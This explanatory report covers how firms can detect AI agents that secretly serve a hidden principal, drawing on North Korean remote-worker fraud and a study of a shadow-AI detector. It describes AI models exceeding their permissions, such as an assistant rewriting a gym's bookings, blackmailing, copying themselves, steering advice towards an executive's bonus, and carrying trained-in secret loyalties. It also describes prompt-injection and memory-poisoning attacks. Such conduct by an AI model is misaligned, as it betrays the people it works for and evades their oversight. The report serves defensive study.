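# Detecting AI agents that secretly serve an undisclosed principal inside organizations

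## What does it mean for an AI agent to serve an undisclosed principal?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, databases or code execution. Firms now give agents work that employees used to do, and with the work goes access to the firm's systems. An agent serves an undisclosed principal when the firm believes that the agent works for it, while the agent's actions advance the interests of someone the firm does not know about. That someone might be a competitor, a software vendor, a criminal group or a foreign state. The best documented human parallel is the North Korean IT worker who takes a remote job under a false identity. (Lawyers use "undisclosed principal" more narrowly, for a principal whose existence the other party to a contract does not know of.)

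### What a firm hands over, and to whose direction

A language model on its own only produces text. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries say that a model becomes an agent when it has external tools, external data, a memory, a planning workflow and permission to act. In practice, a firm gives the agent credentials (the keys or tokens it logs in with) and tools that let it send an email or query a database. The memory keeps notes from one session to the next. The operator, the person or organization that runs the agent, also writes standing instructions that the model receives with every task.

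Firms often grant an agent more access than its task needs. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings. Many agents run with all the permissions of the employee who uses them, according to a post that the company QA sponsored on the site of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

A hypothetical pump manufacturer uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent reads bids from foundries to supply castings, ranks the bidders on price, quality and delivery, and emails them questions and decisions. It has a mailbox, access to the supplier database, a memory of past dealings and a page of standing instructions from the head of purchasing. One week it puts a foundry first even though its bid is three per cent higher than the second-ranked bid, and gives reliable delivery as the reason. The manager finds this reason plausible, and it may well be correct.

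*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines the principal as the party on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom its behaviour remains answerable. An honest purchasing agent produces its ranking on behalf of the manufacturer and answers to the manufacturer for it. An agent with an undisclosed principal still answers to the manufacturer on paper, but acts for somebody else. For detection, whom the agent acts for matters more than whom it answers to, so a principal is best understood as the person or organization whose interests an agent is acting to serve.

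Model companies publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed root rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer (the customer who builds a product on the model), the user, and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. At the pump maker, the head of purchasing has the developer's role, a buyer who types in a request is a user, and a bid is only something to read. A sentence in a bid that looks like a command should therefore have no effect, although OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully behave as intended. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

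When people act as agents for others, there is no close equivalent to this layering. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the company that made the AI is a third party in the relationship between user and agent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) adds that loyalty depends on roles, so a model has to judge whose interests it represents and who has authority to see which information. The agent can acquire a different loyalty through any party that helps shape it.

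### Four routes to the same ranking

Suppose first that the manufacturer does not run the agent. It pays a freelance consultant to rank bids, and the consultant runs an agent on a private account. The favoured foundry pays the consultant a commission, and the agent has standing instructions to prefer that foundry. This is the hidden operator route, although the operator may be hiding who pays them rather than who they are. The agent need not disobey anyone, because the consultant is the developer and a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The consultant and the foundry know of the arrangement and hold most of the evidence, which is in the agent's account, its instructions and the payments. The manufacturer sees rankings and emails.

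*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same gap for romance scams, sockpuppet accounts and attacks on websites, where the victim sees the agent's behaviour but cannot directly connect it to the responsible operator. The manufacturer has one advantage over those victims, because it signed a contract with someone and can ask who that is.

An outsider can also make an agent serve them when the manufacturer runs the agent itself, by altering its tools, memory or instructions. One method is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its principal. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents real attempts. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, most of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking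 a button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, including a security vendor.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later signs a large contract with the cloud provider that the assistant recommends. The 50 prompts are real evidence of attempts, but they are a poor guide to how often the attempts work. Microsoft found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

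At the pump maker, the agent's memory might contain a line that nobody in purchasing wrote, calling the foundry the most dependable source of castings. A tampered tool could do more harm. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the identity of a trusted agent. In cases like these, only the outsider knows of the arrangement, but the firm has access to much of the evidence, including the stored memories, the bid documents, the configuration of each tool and the record of links that employees clicked.

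The vendor that sells the manufacturer its agent may have a commercial interest in the agent's choices. For example, it might collect a referral fee on every order the foundry wins, and have set the agent to prefer that foundry when bids are close. The vendor and the foundry know this, but the manufacturer may have no way to see it, because each layer of instructions can be invisible to the layer beneath. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of developer or system messages, and that developers may not be aware of system messages. The evidence would be in the vendor's hidden instructions, ranking code and contracts with the foundry.

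Laboratory results suggest that models readily go along with such steering. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers nudged models towards sponsored options and ran each test 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the sponsored airline in 79 trials even though the user had asked to book a different one, and it recommended a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100. GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer GPT models in the same experiments had apparently learned to refuse irrelevant promotion, but they still promoted predatory financial products.

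Checking an agent's statements for accuracy would not establish whether it serves an undisclosed principal. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards a commercially favoured action. It also cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those endorsed by the platform. If purchasing agents do the same, a seller has good reason to leave the label off.

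The interest need not be a fee. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that scrapes training data for its model provider while doing a task for a user, and treats this as a breach of the principal-agent relationship. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, but they do not extend this ban to a software company that builds a purchasing product on the model. Such a company may steer customers towards particular goods.

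The last route is through the model itself. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a disposition that someone intentionally caused in a model, that advances a specific actor's interests, and that is not disclosed to operators, auditors or users. These loyalties vary in when they appear and what they lead the model to do. A narrow one might lead the model to raise the foundry's score whenever the foundry's name appears in a bid. With a broad one, the model would look for ways to help the foundry's owner in every task and adapt its methods to each. The agent's instructions, memory and tools could all be free of tampering. Whoever inserted the loyalty knows about it, but *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* stresses that it can be hidden even from the company that developed the model. The evidence is in the training data, the model's internal states,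 and its choices under the activation condition, meaning the circumstances in which the hidden behaviour appears. The manufacturer's own records would show those choices but not what caused them.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into models with public weights. Proponents of the concept also cite a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, but that case is weaker. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Without intent, the behaviour falls outside the definition, though users would have seen much the same thing if it had been intended. For the pump maker, tampering with the model itself is probably the least likely of the four routes. Tampering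 with a model that thousands of firms use is excessive if the aim is to sell castings, and makes more sense for a state or a very large company with interests in many of those firms.

### Explanations without a hidden principal

The agent may also have ranked the more expensive foundry first for reasons that involve no outsider. It may have misread a delivery date. OpenAI separates such execution errors from the pursuit of a wrong objective. Over many rounds, simple misreadings will probably help and hurt all the bidders, but some errors consistently favour one bidder. An agent that overrates long documents, for example, will keep favouring whichever foundry writes the longest bids. A steady tilt towards one supplier is therefore a reason to look further, but not proof of disloyalty.

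An agent that oversteps on behalf of its acknowledged principal fails in a different way. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts an incident from August in which an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The gym and the other customer had cause to complain, but the assistant's actions benefited its own user, and nobody was secretly directing it.

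An open conflict of interest can produce the same ranking as a concealed one. OpenAI's examples include a shop's agent that is instructed to steer customers towards the shop's products. A customer who knows that the agent works for the shop can allow for that. Likewise, if the vendor had told the manufacturer about the referral fee, the manufacturer could have discounted the advice or bought another product.

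*Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a borderline case. In one trial, a model advised a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. The model noted in its reasoning trace that ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. It recommended ending the programme, citing execution risk, missing expertise and pressure on margins. The chief executive is part of the firm, and the firm itself set the bonus, so the principal is not a hidden outsider. But the trial shows advice shifting towards one person's gain while the stated reasons are all about the business.

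Finally, an AI might pursue aims of its own. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, collect laboratory cases in which models sabotaged work, attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, none of which requires an outside beneficiary. A secret loyalty does have a particular beneficiary, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties* argues that this helps defenders, because they can test how a model treats a specific person or company. If an AI is pursuing its own aims, there may be no such person or company to test for.

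### Does an insider need a motive?

The case for treating AI systems as insiders comes from personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of trusted staff. Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's agency for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute made it in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays an organization's trust by exploiting, in potentially harmful ways, the access it gave them to things it values. They then write, "Replace 'person' with 'entity' and the definition works for AIs." They argue that the same broad scheme of protection should therefore apply, with checks before the organization grants trust and monitoring afterwards. For detection, it is more useful to define an insider as anyone or anything with legitimate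 access to an organization's systems, whether or not it abuses that access, because a firm has to check its agents before it knows whether any of them has betrayed it.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) compare human and AI insiders on several characteristics. One is external influence, the extent to which an outside party directs the harmful acts. They judge that the most dangerous human insiders are those whom a capable outsider recruits and directs. Another is timing, whether the insider turns before or after joining the organization. Most known human insiders turned after they joined. An AI agent with a trained-in loyalty has it before the firm deploys the agent, much like a spy who applies for a job, whereas a poisoned memory turns an agent already at work.

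The obvious objection is that software has no motive, whereas a human traitor wants money or revenge, or believes in a cause. "Betrayal" therefore seems an odd word for a program that computes a ranking. Martin and Mercer concede much of this. They find the idea of benign intentions "less clear-cut" for AI systems, and they think apparent deceit in a language model may only result from probabilistic reasoning over ambiguous prompts.

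Two replies seem to me stronger than any argument about machine intentions.

First, official definitions never required a motive. Pistillo and colleagues quote the US National Insider Threat Task Force, whose definition covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA also covers carelessness and mistakes. Second, detection concerns whom the actions benefit. In all four versions of the pump maker's story, the foundry, its owner or someone in their pay has an ordinary human motive. The agent only has to make the ranking serve that interest, and an investigator can study the ranking without any theory of the model's motives.

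Benefit alone proves little, since every award benefits the winner. Proof that the foundry gains because of who it is would count, for instance if the same bid under another name would have come second. So would evidence of a channel between the foundry and the agent, such as a payment or a planted memory.

The objection still limits what firms can borrow from personnel security. Vetting officers look for large debts, criminal associates and suspicious travel, and Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalents in an AI system. Pistillo and colleagues add that most existing insider programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", and so may not cover AI models. Checks on who controls an account, where the work really takes place and where the money goes depend much less on the worker's psychology.

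## How did North Korean IT workers hide whom they served, and what exposed them?

North Korea has sent thousands of skilled programmers into remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Many of them work from North Korea itself, China or Russia. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), dated July 31, a group of governments warned employers that paying such a worker may break those governments' national laws. Hardly any company would knowingly take that risk. A company that unknowingly hires one often gets a competent programmer, but it is wrong about who is doing the work, where that person is and who ends up with the wages.

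### One employee, several people

The worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. In *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025), a man who escaped the scheme says he used to advertise for help with software projects. When engineers replied, he stole their identities and applied for jobs as them. Other workers rent an identity from a willing owner. Evan Gordenker, an investigator at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Gerut about a typical approach, in which the worker poses as a Japanese developer, offers someone $200 a week to be the face of his company in the United States, and then asks for photos of an identity card. The advantage of renting an identity over stealing one is that the owner can later appear in person.

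North Korean IT workers apply for jobs in bulk. The security company Recorded Future saw one cluster of operators apply to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). The workers use AI tools to help tailor their résumés, and some pay freelancers to fill in application forms. The person interviewed may be a stand-in who does none of the work, so the FBI advised employers in July 2025 to keep images of interviewees and compare them with the faces at later meetings.

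A new hire normally receives a company laptop, which would expose the worker if it connected from Pyongyang. The worker therefore has it sent to a facilitator, a person paid to lend an identity, address, face or internet connection. The facilitator keeps the laptop running at home, so it reaches the employer's network through an ordinary American internet connection. A place that keeps employer-issued laptops online this way is called a laptop farm.

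The worker then operates the laptop from abroad. Some facilitators install remote desktop software such as AnyDesk or TeamViewer, which company help desks also use. Others attach a device called a KVM (for keyboard, video and mouse), often a PiKVM or a TinyPilot, which sends the laptop's screen image over the internet and relays the worker's keystrokes back. Security software that looks for suspicious programs may miss the device because it installs no software on the laptop.

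Many of the workers do the job themselves, and Gerut reports that some deceived executives called them their best employees. The FBI's October 13 notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), describes others who win a job and then pay a freelancer, usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do it.

The workers' wages often go into another person's bank account, and that person keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 per cent of the workers' earnings.

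Employers lose data even when a worker has no plan to steal any. Most workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can track the day's work, and the recordings end up on machines outside the employer's control. Prosecutors also allege deliberate theft. According to an indictment that the Justice Department announced in June 2025, two North Koreans won the trust of a blockchain company in Atlanta and a token company in Serbia, were given access to virtual currency, and took more than $900,000 of it. Workers have also threatened to leak company data unless the company pays a large sum, as Greig reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

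### What the prosecutions established

US prosecutors have mostly brought the facilitators to court, because the workers live in countries that rarely cooperate. Court records therefore contain much more detail about laptops and bank accounts than about what the workers did inside the companies.

Christina Chapman used a house in Arizona to run the laptop farm with the highest known revenue. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there in October 2023, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Chapman had labelled each laptop with a note giving the company and the borrowed identity that went with it. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

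Kejia Wang ran a more elaborate operation from New Jersey. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he supervised at least five people who kept laptops in their homes. He and one of them, Zhenxing Wang, created shell companies with no employees to make the workers seem affiliated with real US businesses. Someone overseas used this network to access a Californian defence contractor's files and take export-controlled data.

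Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, supplied the identities. Overseas workers could buy or rent them on his website, Upworksell.com, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two smaller cases. Erick Prince supplied "certified" IT workers through his own company, so the clients did not hire the workers directly. Matthew Knoot received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real man whose identity the conspirators had stolen.

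| Defendant and date of sentence | Identities | Firms deceived | Revenue | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, July 2025 | 68 | 311 | over $17 million | 102 months |
| Didenko, February 2026 | up to 871 under his management | 40 | hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, April 2026 | at least 80 | over 100 | over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Knoot, May 2026 | "Andrew M." | at least 4 | over $250,000 | 18 months |
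| Prince, May 2026 | at least 3 workers, number of identities not stated | over 64, with co-defendants | over $943,000 | 18 months |

Hiding the workers cost little compared with the wages they earned. Knoot received $15,100, about 6 per cent of the wages that his laptop farm brought in. Chapman received about $177,000, or 1 per cent. The Wangs and four other hosts together received nearly $700,000, at most 14 per cent. The companies in Knoot's case spent far more on auditing and repairing their systems, over $500,000, which was about twice what they had paid in wages.

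### Warning signs, and why no single one is enough

Several people make up what the company thinks is one employee, and most of the published warning signs are mismatches between them. The July alert advises job platforms to look for account holders whose name differs from the name on the payment account, and for contact or bank details that change often. Workers change these details because banks and platforms keep closing their accounts, so the frequent changes are partly a result of earlier enforcement.

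When a team shares one account, different people may answer messages at different times of day. The platform may record logins from several internet addresses within a short time, sessions that rarely end, or more working hours than one person could put in. When one person runs several accounts, the accounts may share an internet address or an identity document. Gerut describes a company that unknowingly hired the same man as three different employees, using the same photograph with different hair.

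Remote-control tools reveal that a laptop and its user are in different places. The October notice names the common software and hardware products. It also mentions programs unrelated to the worker's job, such as OBS Studio, a video tool that workers have adapted to set up remote connections.

Innocent people show all of these signs too. They change banks, take a spouse's name, let the help desk take over their screens, and use a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) when they travel. The FBI therefore says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", which adapts the computer-security practice of layering defences. Under this approach, employers keep checking a worker's identity throughout employment and look more closely when enough weak signs coincide.

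In most companies, the warning signs are spread across departments. Suppose a new developer has the laptop sent to an address that is not on the identity card, changes bank accounts twice in three months and has remote desktop software running. Human resources knows about the address, payroll about the bank accounts and the IT department about the software. Each department could reasonably dismiss the one sign it sees, but someone who sees all three has good reason to ask for a live identity check. This is why the FBI wants human resources, IT, security and line managers to share what they know.

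The FBI also warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" that harm legitimate employees and shut out qualified applicants. Where disloyal workers are rare, even a fairly accurate check may flag mostly innocent people. A list of banned names works particularly badly because some of the names belong to people whose identities the North Korean workers stole. Suspicion based on appearance or accent would be worse. Mick Baccio, president of a cybersecurity non-profit, told Gerut that some people in Western companies find it hard to tell Asian ethnic groups apart.

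### How companies found the workers

A keystroke delay was the first sign of a North Korean IT worker at Amazon. A staffing agency had filled an administrator's job with someone who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the usual few dozen. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that Amazon watched the worker for a few days, obtained the job application and then ended the engagement. The laptop was in the home of a woman whose prison sentence and number of victims match Chapman's.

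A slow connection could have caused the same delay, but the delay led Amazon to check the worker's application. The application listed the kinds of foreign schools and former employers that Amazon had seen in other North Korean applications. Amazon needed both the network evidence and the recruitment evidence to make its case.

KnowBe4, a security training company, unknowingly hired a North Korean IT worker as an engineer. The worker had passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real person. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that the worker's laptop began to load malware as soon as it arrived. Alerts started at 9:55 pm on July 15, 2024. When the security team contacted the worker, the worker blamed a router problem and would not take a call. The team isolated the laptop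 at about 10:20 pm. Because KnowBe4 detected the malware, the same alerts would not have exposed a worker who spent the first weeks only writing code.

Microsoft's *Imposter for hire* describes a case in which hardware exposed the workers. Through threat hunting, in which analysts search records without waiting for an alarm, Microsoft's incident responders found four user accounts connecting PiKVM remote-control devices to company workstations. They linked the activity to Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for a group of North Korean remote workers. They then disabled the accounts, restored the affected machines from clean backups and used audit logs to retrace the intruders' actions. Microsoft does not report how long the devices had been in place.

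Another Microsoft team found a sign that shows up only when someone compares accounts. Many companies require a second proof of identity at login, such as a prompt on the employee's phone. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes a single device that repeatedly supplied this proof for several employees' accounts at the same company. Microsoft reports that its response protected more than 40 organizations and that it notified affected customers less than 30 minutes after the first detection, though the workers could have been there for months before that.

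In April 2026 Microsoft extended the search to the period before hiring. Workday, a widely used personnel system, logs the requests that applicants' accounts make when they look at a job, upload a résumé or submit a questionnaire. Genuine applicants make the same requests, but Microsoft noticed several outside accounts making them in the same repeating pattern, which suggested that one team was behind many applicants. After a hire, the worker's payroll was often set up from an internet address that Microsoft already associated with the group. A rise in "impossible travel" alerts followed. These go off when one account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins.

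This method gives a company its earliest chance to act, but it depends on prior knowledge. The searches Microsoft published for its customers mostly filter for internet and email addresses already under suspicion. A team with new addresses would evade those filters, although the repeating pattern might still be visible.

A February 2026 case at an Australian healthcare company comes closest to what the FBI recommends. Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* reports that the security company Huntress examined six months of login records and found that three employees had repeatedly connected through the same commercial VPN and proxy services, which conceal a user's location. That alone would have been weak evidence, but ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* adds that two of them had passports supposedly issued in the same place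 at the same time, had supplied very similar energy bills, and apparently lived on the same street. Huntress treats all three as suspected North Korean workers, but no court has tested that conclusion.

Most of the short intervals in these accounts are between the first alarm and the response. The time from hiring to the first alarm can be much longer. The Hacker News reports that a suspected worker in a sales job came under investigation 13 days after starting, but Nike paid one of the workers in Chapman's network for five months. According to the indictment in the virtual-currency case, the thefts came about 9 and 15 months after the two men were hired, and both employers had trusted them until then.

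### How the scheme adapted

Successive searches have found fewer devices per address. Chapman had more than 90 laptops in one home. In October 2024, searches of eight locations linked to the Wangs found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per location. In June 2025, the FBI took about 137 laptops from 21 premises, an average of between six and seven each. The Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) lists 187 laptops and KVM devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, an average of fewer than five per home.

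The counts are not strictly comparable, because some include KVM devices and others only laptops. But they fit the FBI's observation that the workers now keep more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in a single raid. Smaller farms also mean fewer accounts share an internet address, which makes one of the warning signs in the July alert less useful.

Facilitators now take identity checks for the workers as well as hosting their laptops. In July 2025 the FBI advised employers to require in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible, to confirm who applicants were and where they lived. By October 2026 it was reporting that workers paid Americans to take urine tests and give fingerprints for them. Such a check shows that a real person exists at the right address, but not that this person does the work.

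Recruiters' tricks also become less effective as the workers learn about them. Some recruiters asked applicants to insult Kim Jong Un, expecting a North Korean to freeze. In August 2025, an independent investigator told a security conference that the workers had caught on. A defector who had known some of them told Gerut that the question might still unsettle a few.

The range of jobs has widened. Besides the healthcare and sales cases, Huntress found a PiKVM in August 2026 on the device of a supposed employee at a financial services firm. Days later, a capture card appeared on the same device. A capture card can feed a video stream into a meeting as if it came from a webcam. The sequence was suspicious, although many people own capture cards. Greig reports that the FBI has also seen workers seek identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring US security clearances, and approach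 serving soldiers about hosting laptops.

On October 13, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Texas searches and charges against 14 people. Prosecutors allege that two Americans among them helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. If so, the scheme continued despite the US government's public warning in May 2022 and the raids and convictions that followed.

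Subcontracting may be the most important change for anyone trying to work out whom a worker serves. If a freelancer in Pakistan does the work, the login records and working hours will point to Pakistan. The FBI concedes that employers may find North Korea's involvement hard to detect. It argues that no other country puts state resources into job fraud on this scale, but that argument is more useful to an agency with hundreds of cases than to an employer with one. The employer sees someone who has secretly subcontracted their job, which people with no link to any government also do. The employer can dismiss the worker for using a false identity without learning who received the money, but the recipient matters if the payments breached sanctions.

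### Learning only from the workers who were caught

Every sign described above comes from workers whom somebody caught or suspected. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said of the worker with the slow keystrokes, "If we hadn't been looking for North Korean workers, we wouldn't have found him." Companies that do not look have no cases to report. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 told Gerut that he had spoken with executives from 50 to 75 companies that had hired North Koreans, most of which do not talk about it publicly. He guessed that there were between 1,000 and 10,000 fake employees worldwide.

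Estimates of the money are no firmer. Gerut cites an FBI estimate of at most $1 billion over five years and a UN panel's estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. Over five years, the UN range would total $1.25 billion to $3 billion, so even its lower end exceeds the FBI's maximum.

The list of signs also depends on how investigators find workers. When they raid a laptop farm, they find workers who share a facilitator. When they search for PiKVM devices, they find workers who use them, and when they check known internet addresses, they find teams that reuse those addresses. Someone with one rented identity, one job, a private host and good work would leave few of these traces. The published signs are therefore probably more common among the workers that companies have caught than among those still in place. Security vendors also have a commercial reason to publicize the cases their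 products solved.

A company could estimate how many North Korean workers the usual signs miss by choosing some remote employees at random, regardless of their records, and verifying each one's identity, location and bank account in person. The visit would have to cover some of the employee's actual work, because a hired stand-in can produce a passport and fingerprints but will probably struggle to explain last week's code.

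## How can a firm find AI agents that its workers have not disclosed?

A remote worker who cannot explain the code they submitted last week may have paid another programmer or used an AI model to write it. If the worker also takes orders from someone outside the firm, an agent running under the worker's login lets that outsider use the worker's access to the firm's systems.

### What fraudulent workers have used AI for

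The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see the prompts workers gave its model, Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already having a job. Work on the visible parts of websites made up 61 per cent of the activity, other programming 26 per cent, interview preparation 10 per cent and server-side work 3 per cent.

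Anthropic concluded that these North Korean workers could not write code, fix errors or send a professional email without help. Its reconstructed examples include questions about how to set up server software and what "^_^" means. Good programmers also ask models basic questions, so the conclusion may be too strong. But if it is right, North Korea no longer needs to train each worker for years, and one person can probably hold several jobs.

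In all of these cases, the worker asks a chat assistant a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. In March 2026 Microsoft described similar uses of AI by Jasper Sleet, the group whose remote-control devices and shared logins it had traced earlier. Members asked models for lists of plausible names, used an app called Faceswap to put their faces into stolen identity documents, and disguised their accents with voice-changing software. Once hired, they used AI to answer colleagues and write snippets of code.

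Microsoft saw only early signs of attackers using agents, and attributed this limited use to unreliability and operational constraints. Its clearest example was another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, which used agentic tools to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. The group was using these tools to prepare attacks on victims, not to do an employee's job.

*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Nisos investigated one cell after a supposed AI architect from Florida applied to work there in June 2025. In the interview, the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers live. When the interviewers asked about a hurricane they had invented, the candidate reported minor rain and wind. Nisos then shipped a rigged laptop to the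 address the candidate gave, and its camera showed a closet stacked with machines. About 40 devices were on the network, about 20 of them in active use, and the cell had several invented employees working at different companies at once. The article describes AI use only in the interview, although agents would be useful to anyone holding that many jobs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In its fraud case, a company advertised its dating apps as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people, while hired workers handled the live video calls. A remote employee could divide up a job in the same way, attending meetings and leaving the rest to an undisclosed agent.

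Some of the hackers in the same report ran teams of agents against many victims for hours or days with little supervision, so technical limits probably don't stop fraudulent workers from using agents. But in the employment cases that investigators have described, the workers used chat assistants.

### What an agent leaves on a computer

The employer usually cannot see what a worker types into a private chat account, but it can examine its own laptops. An agent that runs on a laptop may appear in the list of installed software, and it may have configuration files that record the tool servers it can start and the address of the model it uses. While the agent works, it appears among the running processes, often with a shell (a program that executes typed commands). Unless the model also runs on the laptop, the agent needs a network connection to a model service.

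*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a free Windows program that combines these traces. It is designed to scan every company laptop once an hour and compare what it finds with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and does not record prompts or file contents.

Some agents leave far more traces than others. On Canale's workstation, the commercial coding agent Claude Code left a named process, a connection to Anthropic, an editor extension, configuration folders and a dated history. A home-made agent, a short Python script, left only a connection and a shell. A software inventory would list it as Python, which many developers already have installed.

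### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behavior, but this method can mistake ordinary developer tools for AI agents. An agent stays connected to a remote service and runs commands between messages. The command `npm install`, which programmers use to add code libraries to a project, behaves similarly, since it downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run scripts through a shell.

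Canale and Soulis describe a running program by its behaviour and its identity. Behaviour includes features such as the processes the program starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity means the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same result, so if one is an agent and the other is not, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

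For example, one test agent is a Python script that contacts Anthropic's service every five seconds and sends a command to a shell each time. It is paired with a script that is identical except that it contacts a public index of Python packages.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial, and it applies only when an agent's activity exactly matches that of ordinary automation. Real agents may differ in subtle ways, such as the rhythm at which a model's answer arrives or the short gap between the end of an answer and the next command. A detector could use those differences without knowing any names. Other researchers they cite have identified individual agents from encrypted traffic with some success, but that requires equipment on the network and gives a probability rather than the name of a user.

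Agent Detector uses both behaviour and identity to find agents. Its main rule for home-made agents flags a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a shell, directly or through another program.

### How well the detector did

Canale and Soulis tested their program, Agent Detector, on one workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages, which contacted real services with an invalid key, so no model answered. They also ran nine harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a model-related setting but did not use it. In each test, the programs had 8 seconds to settle, and then Agent Detector scanned three times during 24 seconds of observation. They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

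They compared it with three simpler detectors. One looked for the names of known AI programs, another flagged any scripting program that had an encrypted connection and a shell, and the broadest flagged any program that had both. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
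| Behaviour, scripting programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Outside the test set, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer on the same workstation. These results support the argument about twins, at least for simple rules.

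Agent Detector's perfect score is only limited evidence of how well it would work in a firm. The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five ordinary-user runs. The developers had also corrected it after earlier versions wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting and missed all four agents whose model services share network addresses with other websites, so those five cases were no longer fair tests. The nine harmless workloads were not a random sample of office computing, and even if they had been, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in three.

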